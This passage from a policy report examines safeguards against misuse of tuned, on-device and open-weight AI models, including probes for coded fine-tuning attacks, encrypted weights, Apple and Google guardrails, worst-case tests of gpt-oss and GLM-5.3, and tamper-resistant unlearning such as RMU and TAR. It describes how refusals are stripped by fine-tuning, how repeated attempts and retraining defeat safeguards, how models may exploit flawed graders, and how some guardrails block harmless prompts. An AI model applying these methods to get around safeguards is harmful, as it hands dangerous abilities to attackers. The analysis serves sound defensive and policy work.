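The probe reads the activations at the last token of the request. Youstra and colleagues trained it on several fine-tuned versions of the model at once, so that it would learn signals that survive fine-tuning. It caught 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of the harmful requests in three codes it had not been trained on, one of them from an unfamiliar family. A probe trained only on plain text did much worse, and adding one family of codes to its training produced most of the improvement.

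The benchmark doesn't show whether the probe learned to recognise harm or just codes in general, because every coded request in the test was harmful. This hardly matters for many vendors, since few customers need a secret code and the probe rarely flagged protein sequences, which also look odd. But a customer who works with encrypted or unusual data could face constant false alarms. Youstra and colleagues describe the probe's false positive rates as low to moderate. Because most tuned models are harmless, a vendor would need to measure that rate on its own traffic before blocking anything.

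Youstra and colleagues also did not test attackers who knew about the probe and trained the model to evade it. One of their findings suggests that this might be difficult. After they removed the signal that the first probe had used, they could train another probe on what remained, and they could repeat this about a hundred times with almost no loss of accuracy. An attacker would have to hide many signals to evade all of these probes, but each probe uses only one signal, so a vendor might want to run several.

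The benchmark covers only codes, and its model could not learn the two most secure ones that Youstra and colleagues tried. They expect future models to learn more sophisticated codes. Larger models already learn codes better than smaller models do, so the attack becomes more effective as models improve. Better models also help the defence, since Egler and colleagues' auditor could test for codes only because it was good enough to work them out from examples.

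A customer may also build a product on its tuned model and resell it to thousands of people. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced in November that resellers could attach an anonymous identifier for each end user to their Gemini requests, much as OpenAI recommends for its own models. This helps the provider tell an honest reseller's end users apart, but a hostile customer can invent any number of identifiers.

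### What customers could tune in late 2026

By December 2026, few customers could fine-tune a vendor's newest and strongest closed models. OpenAI had closed its fine-tuning service to new users. According to OpenAI, existing users could still use ordinary fine-tuning on the GPT-4.1 models, whose version names date them to April 2025. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists only o4-mini, a small reasoning model from the same month.

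Google was still expanding its service, and on November 20 Google Cloud made tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. Its announcements of the newer Gemini 4 models that month list many features, but not tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes settings that let customers choose how many times the model goes through their data, how strongly each pass changes it, and how many parameters the training can affect. Each setting also affects how far a customer can push the model from the version Google tested, so a cautious vendor could cap all three for customers it hasn't vetted.

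Microsoft offers tuning of GPT-5 only to customers it has invited (Microsoft, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*). It announced the service in May (Microsoft, 2026). In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies questions and a grader that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a few lines of the customer's own code.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the vendor has to examine the grader as well as the training file, because innocent questions can be paired with a grader that rewards harmful answers. Even an honest customer can write a flawed grader, and Microsoft warns that the model may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of doing the task. Egler and colleagues trained all 13 of their models on example answers, so their detection rates may not apply to reinforcement fine-tuning. Because there is so little evidence about how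 well other checks work on this method, it makes sense to offer it by invitation.

Customers who want more freedom can tune open-weight models on hosted services. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines that handles the hardware while customers direct the training through simple Python code. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions for using the company's own models, whether on Tinker or as a download, and these conditions also cover modified versions. But when a model's weights are public, a customer that the host turns away can download them and run the same training elsewhere.

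## Running the model on phones and customers' own servers

In the middle case between a closed API and open weights, the vendor ships the weights inside a product but doesn't intend to publish them. The product may be a phone, a laptop, or a server that a hospital or an army runs itself, sometimes on a network with no internet connection. Someone other than the vendor physically possesses the machine that holds the model.

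The vendor can still take several precautions, which hold up differently when the device is offline or its owner is hostile.

| Precaution | Device offline | Owner hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights | Works if the device stores the key | Slows the owner down |
| Tie the weights to certified hardware | Works until the key expires | Stops owners who can't defeat the chip |
| Ship a filter with the model | Works, but gets out of date | Fails once the owner can run the weights without it |
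| Send updates | Wait for a connection or a delivery by hand | The owner can refuse them |
| Set licence terms | Still apply, but the vendor can't see a breach | Deter companies more than criminals |

### Locks on the weights

Encryption protects a model file in storage and on its way to the device. But the device has to decrypt the model to run it, so encryption alone can't keep the weights from an owner who controls the device.

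Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 popular Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores. Of the 1,468 apps that stored machine-learning models on the device, 602 (41%) left them unencrypted. A deliberately simple attack still recovered models from 66% of the apps that did use encryption. Apps often shared models from the same suppliers, so recovering 18 models affected 347 apps.

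These figures are dated. Most of the recovered models did jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards, and many apps now use a language model that comes with the phone's operating system, so they never handle its files. Sun and colleagues also explain why app makers couldn't run everything inside the phone's secure area, which is closed to other software. More than half of the apps used the graphics processor to speed up their models, which the secure area couldn't access efficiently.

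Some newer data-centre chips can protect a model while it runs on a graphics processor. A vendor can use them on a customer's server like this:

1. The vendor encrypts the weights and keeps the key.
2. When the server starts, its processor measures the software that has loaded, including the filter, and signs the result with a secret that the chip maker built in.
3. The vendor checks the signature and compares the measurement with software it has approved.
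4. If they match, the vendor sends the key to a protected area of memory that the server's owner can't read.

An owner who removed the filter would change the measurement and get no key, so this design protects the filter as well as the weights. The third step needs a connection, however. A vendor could make each key expire after 30 days, so that a server that stopped checking in would stop working. But a hospital may not accept a model that shuts down because of a network fault. A permanently isolated server needs a key that doesn't expire, and the vendor can't revoke it. A skilled owner can also attack the chip itself, with no time limit. Still, an expensive server under contract is probably one of the niche uses where Casper and colleagues think secure hardware could help.

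### Servers that customers run themselves

A vendor usually knows much more about a company that buys a model for its own servers than about somebody who buys a phone. The vendor can vet the company and require it by contract to keep the filter on, store logs, review flagged requests and install updates promptly.

The customer can then do most of the monitoring the vendor would have done on an API. It may do some of this monitoring better, because it knows which employee sent a request and can ask why. But it sees only its own traffic, so it may miss a pattern that would be obvious to a vendor with thousands of customers. If the customer's management is behind the misuse, outsiders may not find out. A vendor can sue a bank that breaks the contract, but it has much less leverage over a foreign intelligence service.

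On a network cut off from the internet, updates have to arrive on a disk. If a vendor sends one every 90 days and people discover new jailbreaks at random times, each jailbreak keeps working for 45 days on average, plus the time the customer takes to install the fix. But isolation also makes the model hard for outsiders to reach, so the people most likely to misuse it are insiders, whom the customer can identify.

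### Apple's on-device model

Apple includes a language model in the operating systems of its newer phones and computers, and apps send requests to it through Apple's software. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that guardrails on the device check all of the model's input, including the app's instructions and the user's prompt, as well as its output.

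*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) studied the current system on a Mac without opening the model files. A separate safety process held two models of 300 million parameters each, a classifier and a guard for images. After a long request, this process took up 0.7 GiB of the 2.0 GiB of memory that the system was using, or about a third. Keeping the safety models separate lets Apple update them without changing the main model. It is hard to judge how well they work, because Apple has published no model card for the main model and its announcement gives no detection rate.

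Developers can add their own instructions, lists of forbidden words and classifiers, but they can also remove protection. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple employee told developers that they could turn the guardrails off for jobs such as summarising news articles. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training.

The same thread shows why developers wanted the option. One developer working on a camping assistant reported that the guardrails blocked more than half of the prompts, even those about purifying water. Another found that a test version of the system refused to name the capital of France but answered the same question about Gondor, a country in *The Lord of the Rings*. The next test version fixed this. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the developer of a snooker app couldn't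 get an answer about a player named Judd Trump.

People with working apps had little reason to post, so we can't estimate an error rate from these complaints. They do show a drawback of running a model privately. A vendor with an API can measure false alarms in its own traffic, while Apple has to ask developers to send in the prompts that its guardrails wrongly blocked. Apple can still change the guardrails on devices it has already sold. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reported that requests which used to work began failing around the release of iOS 26.5.

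For a time, Apple also gave developers copies of the weights. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit for members of its developer programme who accepted the terms. The toolkit included model files that they could run and train on a Mac or Linux machine to produce an adapter, a small set of extra weights that teaches the model a new skill. They needed Apple's permission to use an adapter in a released app, but not to train or test one. The guardrails are part of Apple's software framework, so a copy running on Linux presumably had none. Apple evidently wasn't relying on keeping these weights secret to prevent serious harm. It dropped support for developers' adapters in the 2026 operating systems. Simon guesses that adapters trained on the previous model would have broken with every update.

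In its usage terms, Apple reserves the right to investigate misuse and cut off access, and lists volume, frequency and patterns of use as possible signs of misuse. It doesn't explain in the terms how it would notice these signs on an offline device.

### Gemini Nano on Android

Google's equivalent is Gemini Nano, which runs inside an Android system service called AICore. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes safety training in the base model, further safety data when Google adapts the model for a particular app, and filters on the phone that check the prompt and the reply. AICore keeps no record of the prompt or reply afterwards. It has no direct internet access and downloads new models through a separate open-source app.

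Google receives mostly technical data. It says this separate app and a related Android service collect crash logs, diagnostics and device identifiers, and that analytics are optional. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) requires app makers to tell users that Google processes metrics data. A crash log can show that the model stopped working, but not that someone used it to plan a fraud.

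Those terms also forbid developers to extract the weights or bypass the filters. Developers choose the prompts and can connect the model to other software, and Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes them "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps. AICore limits how much each app can use the model and blocks any app that isn't open on the screen. One of these limits is meant to save the battery, but together they would also make it hard for a malicious app to write thousands of scam messages overnight. The phone enforces the limits, so they work offline, but they wouldn't restrain somebody who had copied the weights to another machine.

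According to Google's *About Android AICore*, phones download each new model version in the background and keep the old one for up to three days in case the new one fails. But different phones run different generations of Gemini Nano, so a fault in the weights may need a separate fix for each generation. The overview lists three generations for apps that write their own prompts, with the newest only on the Pixel 11 series and three Samsung folding phones.

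### Are the models too small to be dangerous?

Vendors have been able to tolerate these weaknesses mainly because the models are small. Apple's 2025 model had about 3 billion parameters, and the company warned developers not to rely on it for arithmetic, code or facts. Apple gave the example of a list of bagel flavours in which the model put many toppings on the plain bagel. Such a model would be little help in making a nerve agent, so an attacker would gain little by stealing it or switching off its filter.

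Size has since become a less reliable guide. Apple's larger 2026 model has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and it keeps the full set in flash storage instead of working memory. Simon found that the file holding them takes up 4.95 GB, or

4.95 × 8 / 20 ≈ 2 bits per parameter.

Devices can therefore hold much larger models than their working memory suggests. But the extra parameters haven't made this model good at reasoning. Apple still advises developers against using it for basic maths, code or logical reasoning, and it came last of four in Simon's maths test on the laptop.

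Other models on consumer hardware can do more. McCullough (2026), in *Gemma 4*, says Google's openly licensed Gemma 4 can build an entire app or rework old code on a developer's own computer. Smaller versions run on phones. The post is a product announcement without benchmark scores, but writing code is one of the jobs Apple told developers to avoid. Both companies' systems also let a small model make up for missing knowledge by calling other software, such as a search of an online database.

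Gemma 4 is also the basis of the newest Gemini Nano, so anyone who stole Nano would gain little over the close relative they could already download. Because open models are available, the filter on a phone is also a weak defence against determined misuse. A blocked user can run an open model on a laptop, or even on the same device, since Apple's *Foundation Models* explains how developers can use an open-source model through Apple's own framework.

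The argument from size doesn't apply to customers' servers at all. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up

10¹² × 4 / 8 bytes = 500 GB.

The vendor's most capable model would fit on one server with eight 80 GB graphics processors, so the vendor could ship it to a customer. The model's safety would then depend on the customer, the hardware and whatever protection the vendor had trained into the weights.

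Apple says people red-teamed its 2026 models in many languages, but its announcement gives no results. McCullough doesn't mention misuse tests. Knowing how many parameters a model has doesn't replace testing it with its filter off.

### What privacy costs

Running the model locally substantially improves privacy. AICore can check incoming messages for scams without sending them to Google. A server-based version would need a copy of people's private messages, which many would consider worse than the scams. Doctors and lawyers may be unable to use a hosted model for some of their work.

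In exchange, the vendor gives up account monitoring. For a model that summarises recordings and suggests replies, this is a small loss.

Vendors can recover some information without reading anyone's messages. A phone could report how many requests its guardrails blocked each week without reporting what they were. A sudden jump after an update would alert the vendor to a fault like the one that hit the snooker app. The vendor wouldn't catch criminals this way, because they could turn the reporting off.

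Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its larger models, is another compromise. Apple says these servers never store users' data or share it with anyone, including Apple. The company can still update a filter or withdraw a model for everyone, which it can't do on a phone that stays offline. But without records, Apple can't link requests over time.

Running a model on people's own devices gives them more privacy, and it poses little risk to others if the model is safe enough with its filter removed. But if the vendor's case for safety depends on watching accounts, the model should stay on servers where the vendor can do that.

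## Testing open weights for what a downloader could do

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it has to find out beforehand what other people could make the model do. Testing the model as released won't reveal this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model scored about zero on detailed questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to get better at biology, and the copy scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%.

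More training can also add abilities that the released model lacked. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI's page for that model, it has the same base as GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, and all the improvement came from later training. On ExploitBench, a test of turning real software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4. Testing GLM-5.2 at its release in June 2026 would have missed the ability Z.AI got from the same base two months later. Few downloaders have Z.AI's data and staff, but Z.AI says the ability grew faster than it expected.

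Before it can sensibly choose how to release a model, the developer has to decide which attackers to plan for, test copies of the model that have lost their safeguards or gained harmful skills, and compare the results with what people can already get.

### Which attackers to plan for

Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor. The table matches each with a suitable test.

| Actor | What it can do | What to test |
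|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Run the model with existing tools and published jailbreaks | The released model, and altered copies that others might share |
| Skilled developer | Retrain the model lightly on one machine | A copy without refusals |
| Professional team | Retrain it fully and build agents around it | A copy trained in the harmful field and given good tools |
| Well-resourced group | Use its own data, and computing power comparable to a developer's | The same, with the developer's best methods and a large budget |

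One professional team can share its altered copy of a model with everyone else, so a developer can't skip the harder tests just because most users lack the skill to alter the model themselves. Size offers some protection, and Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so its weights are 753 GB even at one byte each. But people can rent the hardware, so the size mainly makes misuse more expensive.

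OpenAI planned for a group that had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This seems sensible, because a group that could build its own would gain much less from the release.

Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker in more detail, covering technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. They would write this down before testing, as medical researchers do with the analysis plan for a trial, to make it harder to choose a conveniently weak attacker afterwards. OpenAI's description covers skill, data and money but not time, which is a significant omission because people can keep retraining open weights for years.

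### How easily refusals come off

*TamperBench* tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. It scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the answers complied and how specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the search for the most harmful answers produced a copy of Qwen3-8B too damaged to be of much use. Its score on the same test fell from 59% to 18%.

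For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no extra defences against tampering reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 models had such defences, but these mostly failed. In a smaller check on larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so greater size didn't make refusals harder to remove.

Attackers may not have to tamper with the model. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4-Pro occasionally refused, but that a few repeated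 attempts got past these refusals.

Unless a developer has strong evidence that its safeguards resist tampering, it should assume that a determined downloader will have a copy that doesn't refuse. The risk then depends on how much that copy can do. *TamperBench* gives little information about this, since a model can give a convincing answer without being able to help anyone build a weapon.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

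OpenAI tested for this kind of help in biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third danger its safety framework tracks, because it judged gpt-oss to be far below the level of concern.

Wallace and colleagues further trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement fine-tuning. They first made a version that refused almost no harmful requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained a biology version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and a cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

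Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could significantly help a novice create a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get through jailbreaks. They also compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the results for the biology version of gpt-oss.

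| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

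The model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. In four further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data. This seems to have made little difference. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that was trained without this reduction.

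The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and o3 did at least as well on every test. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most of the failures came from problems unrelated to cybersecurity knowledge, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches too early. Other ways of improving the model's performance added four percentage points at most.

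Repeated attempts did help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention, but a team searching downloaded source code for flaws could make them in private. With open weights, no vendor would see the traffic either.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

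### How far to trust the result

This was the right kind of test, but it didn't establish the worst case, because a better-equipped attacker might have got further. Wallace and colleagues say their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. They also didn't try to restore the dangerous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

The researchers also didn't retrain the rival open models. With the same retraining, DeepSeek or Kimi might have matched gpt-oss on the troubleshooting test. The study may therefore have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become while overestimating how much its release would add to the danger from existing open models.

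The margin of safety in biology was also narrow. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released the month before, as High in biology. Zhang points out that the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on the test of practical knowledge.

Some outside critics doubt that any such test can show a release is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could respond by adding filters and monitoring accounts, but an open-weight developer with the same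 result has to withhold the weights or accept the uncertainty.

Krueger's point is a reason to demand a wide margin below the danger level, but testing is still useful. If a model fails at basic steps after experts have spent months seriously training it, that is decent evidence about what a smaller group could do with it soon afterwards. The evidence gets weaker as the model approaches the danger level and as training methods improve. The gpt-oss result may not generalise to other models, since OpenAI's further training had hardly any effect on it, while further training more than doubled GLM-5.3's exploitation score.

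### The argument from marginal risk

The usual argument for publishing a fairly capable model is that its marginal risk is small. If anyone can already download a model that is as good at biology, withholding another one adds no protection. OpenAI relied partly on this argument. When it compared gpt-oss without a browser with other open models, at least one scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

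The result depends heavily on which models the developer compares its own with. A comparison with o3 without refusals is fair only if attackers can get most of o3's ability through jailbreaks. That is a poor assumption for a closed model whose filters take experts many hours to defeat. An open model that only matched such a model would still give people an ability they couldn't easily get before. The developer should therefore compare its model with closed models that have their safeguards on, and estimate how much of their ability an attacker could still get.

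Even an accurate comparison has a weakness, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. A series of releases can each add very little and still reach a dangerous level together. Suppose that the best open model scores 50 on some test, that a score of 80 would mean real help for a novice, and that developers may publish any model within three points of the best one available. The scores of successive releases could then be

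53, 56, 59, ... , 80.

The tenth release reaches the danger level even though every release passed the test. If developers had to stay within three points of the original 50, the second release would have failed.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it would make a developer withhold a model that is no better than one people already have. The marginal argument is strong in that case. It is weakest for a developer whose model would be the first to reach 80, since nobody can yet download an equivalent. That developer needs an absolute limit, and being only three points better than the last model does not justify crossing it.

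Tse and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing each release with the best closed models. They recommend the most intensive tests and an outside audit for an open model that would surpass the closed ones, and lighter checks for one well behind them. They also want developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of past releases should change the threshold.

### How long closed models keep an ability scarce

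Marginal risk also depends on timing. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months, releasing one today gives attackers that level of ability three months earlier. Filters and account checks on a closed model likewise limit access to a given level of ability only until an open model reaches it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this interval with an index of general ability. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December 2026, had matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. By December 3, another 29 days had passed without a better open model, so Raschka put the current gap at 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. Kimi was already available and scored higher, so Ergo didn't raise the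 level of general ability that people could download.

The gap between open and closed models seems to be longer in cybersecurity, which the research group Epoch AI tracks with a separate index. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on the index, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

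AISI warned in July that this didn't show whether open models would soon repeat the large jumps in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro had come close. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to approved organisations in June, and Kimi's weights became public in November. Restricting access to Mythos 5 therefore kept the tested skills scarce for about five months.

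Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are rough. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap looks almost half as long on public benchmarks as on private ones. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can make the models look worse than they are. Raschka points out that closed developers may also have reached the same scores months earlier with unreleased models. For misuse, the relevant period is the time between public releases, when outsiders had only the safeguarded version.

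Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that progress in open models has largely settled the dispute over restricting the strongest closed ones. That goes too far, because if defenders have the closed model for five months while attackers don't, they can search their own software for flaws and fix many of them. A few months helps much less in biology, because vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take longer to put in place.

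Even in cybersecurity, defenders have to get fixes to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. It did this for six releases of the browser, and each attack cost roughly $1,000. A fix therefore gives limited protection if attackers can study it before most people have installed it.

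### Releasing GLM-5.3 in stages

GLM-5.3 was a difficult case for its developer because its skill at finding software flaws could help both security teams and criminals. It scored slightly higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, well below their 78.0 and 76.5.

On August 14, 2026, Z.AI announced that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened the safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments, and an API followed before the public download. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which has since written a risk framework with Z.AI, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons, according to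 eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

The launch gave defenders a public ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Z.AI, which opened the ledger, also offered to scan other projects' code for bugs with a GLM model.

Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the published model, and the weights have been downloaded from its page more than 410,000 times in a month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the temporary restrictions on GLM-5.3 with the lasting ones that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their strongest cybersecurity models.

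Two weeks is short compared with a gap of six or seven months. It is enough time to fix urgent flaws in a few important projects, but not to get the fixes onto most people's computers. Z.AI also announced the length of the delay before its partners had finished testing, which made it look more like advance notice of a release than a test the model could fail.

If a short delay isn't enough, Tse and colleagues suggest that developers keep the model on an API while evaluation continues, give vetted researchers access, or let only approved users download the weights. The last option preserves more of the benefits of openness, but any approved user could leak a copy.

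A staged release would be a stronger safeguard if the developer decided in advance which test results would stop it. For example, the developer could commit to keeping the model on its API if a retrained copy completes a simulated network attack that no open model has completed before.

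## Building protections that stay in downloaded weights

A developer can try to make a model's weights harder to misuse before publishing them. No such protection is permanent, because training produced everything in the weights and more training can change any of it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make undoing them laborious. The amount of work depends largely on what the attacker has to restore.

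A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous virus usually still knows about it. Refusal is a learned behavior that a little further training can undo, which is why ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Ten examples can't teach a model a field of science, so if it never learned about the virus, an attacker has to find the missing material and either train the model on it or supply it with each question.

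Developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models instead of only training them to refuse to share it. They have removed the knowledge from finished models, trained models to resist relearning it, and excluded it from the training data.

### Unlearning hides more than it removes

Unlearning is extra training that lowers a finished model's ability in a chosen subject. Researchers often use a method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) as the standard of comparison. It changes the model's activations. Suppose that *x* is hazardous text and *y* is ordinary text, that *h* gives the activations of the model in training and *h*₀ those of the original, and that **u** is a fixed random vector. RMU trains the model to make this sum small:

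‖*h*(*x*) − *c* · **u**‖² + *α* ‖*h*(*y*) − *h*₀(*y*)‖²

The left-hand term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards noise, and the right-hand term keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. The constant *c* sets the size of the noise, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. The finished model does badly on the hazardous subject and behaves more or less normally on other subjects.

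Scrambling the activations stops a model from getting from a question to its answer, but the knowledge can remain in the weights. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest checking for this by training the model on unrelated text, which should not bring back a subject the model has really lost. They applied this test to two safeguards that use a similar scrambling step, and both failed. One of them, RepNoise, is meant to stop a model from answering harmful questions, but the model largely recovered that ability after training on 100 harmless examples.

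Hidden knowledge can also come back by accident. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) lists fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, jailbreaks and rephrased questions among the things that undo unlearning. A hospital that trains a downloaded model on its own paperwork could therefore unknowingly restore what the developer had tried to remove.

### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to make unlearning last by attacking the model during training. The method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning or a similar treatment, then runs two loops, one inside the other.

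1. The inner loop plays the attacker. It takes the current model and fine-tunes it for several steps to recover the hazardous knowledge.
2. The outer loop plays the defender. It measures how much the attacked version recovered and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will recover less.

The outer loop looks for weights *θ* that minimise

*λ*₁ · E[*R*(attack(*θ*))] + *λ*₂ · *K*(*θ*)

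Here attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many attacks. *R* is high when the attacked model has regained the knowledge. *K* is high when the defended model gets worse at predicting ordinary text or when its activations for that text drift. The two *λ*s set how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. Calculating exactly how a small change in *θ* would affect the result of a whole attack may be infeasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the correction to *θ*.

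The choice of *R* mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding uncertainty worked better, and the attacked model then spread its guesses over many possible next words throughout the simulated attack.

They tested the result against up to 28 attacks and reported that it resisted as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights. Earlier safeguards had often failed within a handful of steps.

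### How TAR held up

Later testing contradicted the claim. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model, using the original code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random choices made during training. They scored the model on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology on which guessing scores 25%. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third brought the score to about 45%. In the best rerun of each attack, the model scored above 60%, close to its score before TAR was applied. Training on text chosen to exclude the hazardous material also restored much of the score, so TAR had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

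Sarah Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a thesis at MIT, found the same inconsistency. TAR made a model more resistant than one with no safeguards, but an identical attack could succeed from one starting point and fail from another. For a defender this is almost as bad as failing every time. If an attack works in one run out of five, someone who runs it ten times has a

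1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

chance of succeeding at least once, and once is enough. Averages conceal the problem. The main results for TAR were averages over the 28 attacks, but an attacker would use whichever one worked best.

TAR also made the model much less useful. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, checked 11 models every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. They combined the results into one score:

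∫ safety(*t*) × capability(*t*) d*t*

The score is the product of safety and capability, integrated over the whole attack. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on general tests. Because the two are multiplied, a model can't score well by performing badly at everything. The TAR model came last, with about 0.15, while an ordinary Llama 3.1 model with no special defence scored 0.316.

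The TAR model's safety component was 0.917, while guessing on a four-option test would give 0.75. The model therefore answered fewer questions correctly than guessing would, which probably means it was breaking down. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, but each test had only 100 questions, so its lead over the undefended model is very weak evidence of a real difference.

Other attackers don't train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined three small open models. One had gone through safety-focused pretraining, and another had a safeguard intended to make the model self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. Tampering that took fewer resources and no training still raised the rate of harmful replies substantially. The study measured whether models would comply, so it is better evidence about refusals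 than about missing knowledge. But it shows that a defence against fine-tuning may do little against other kinds of tampering.

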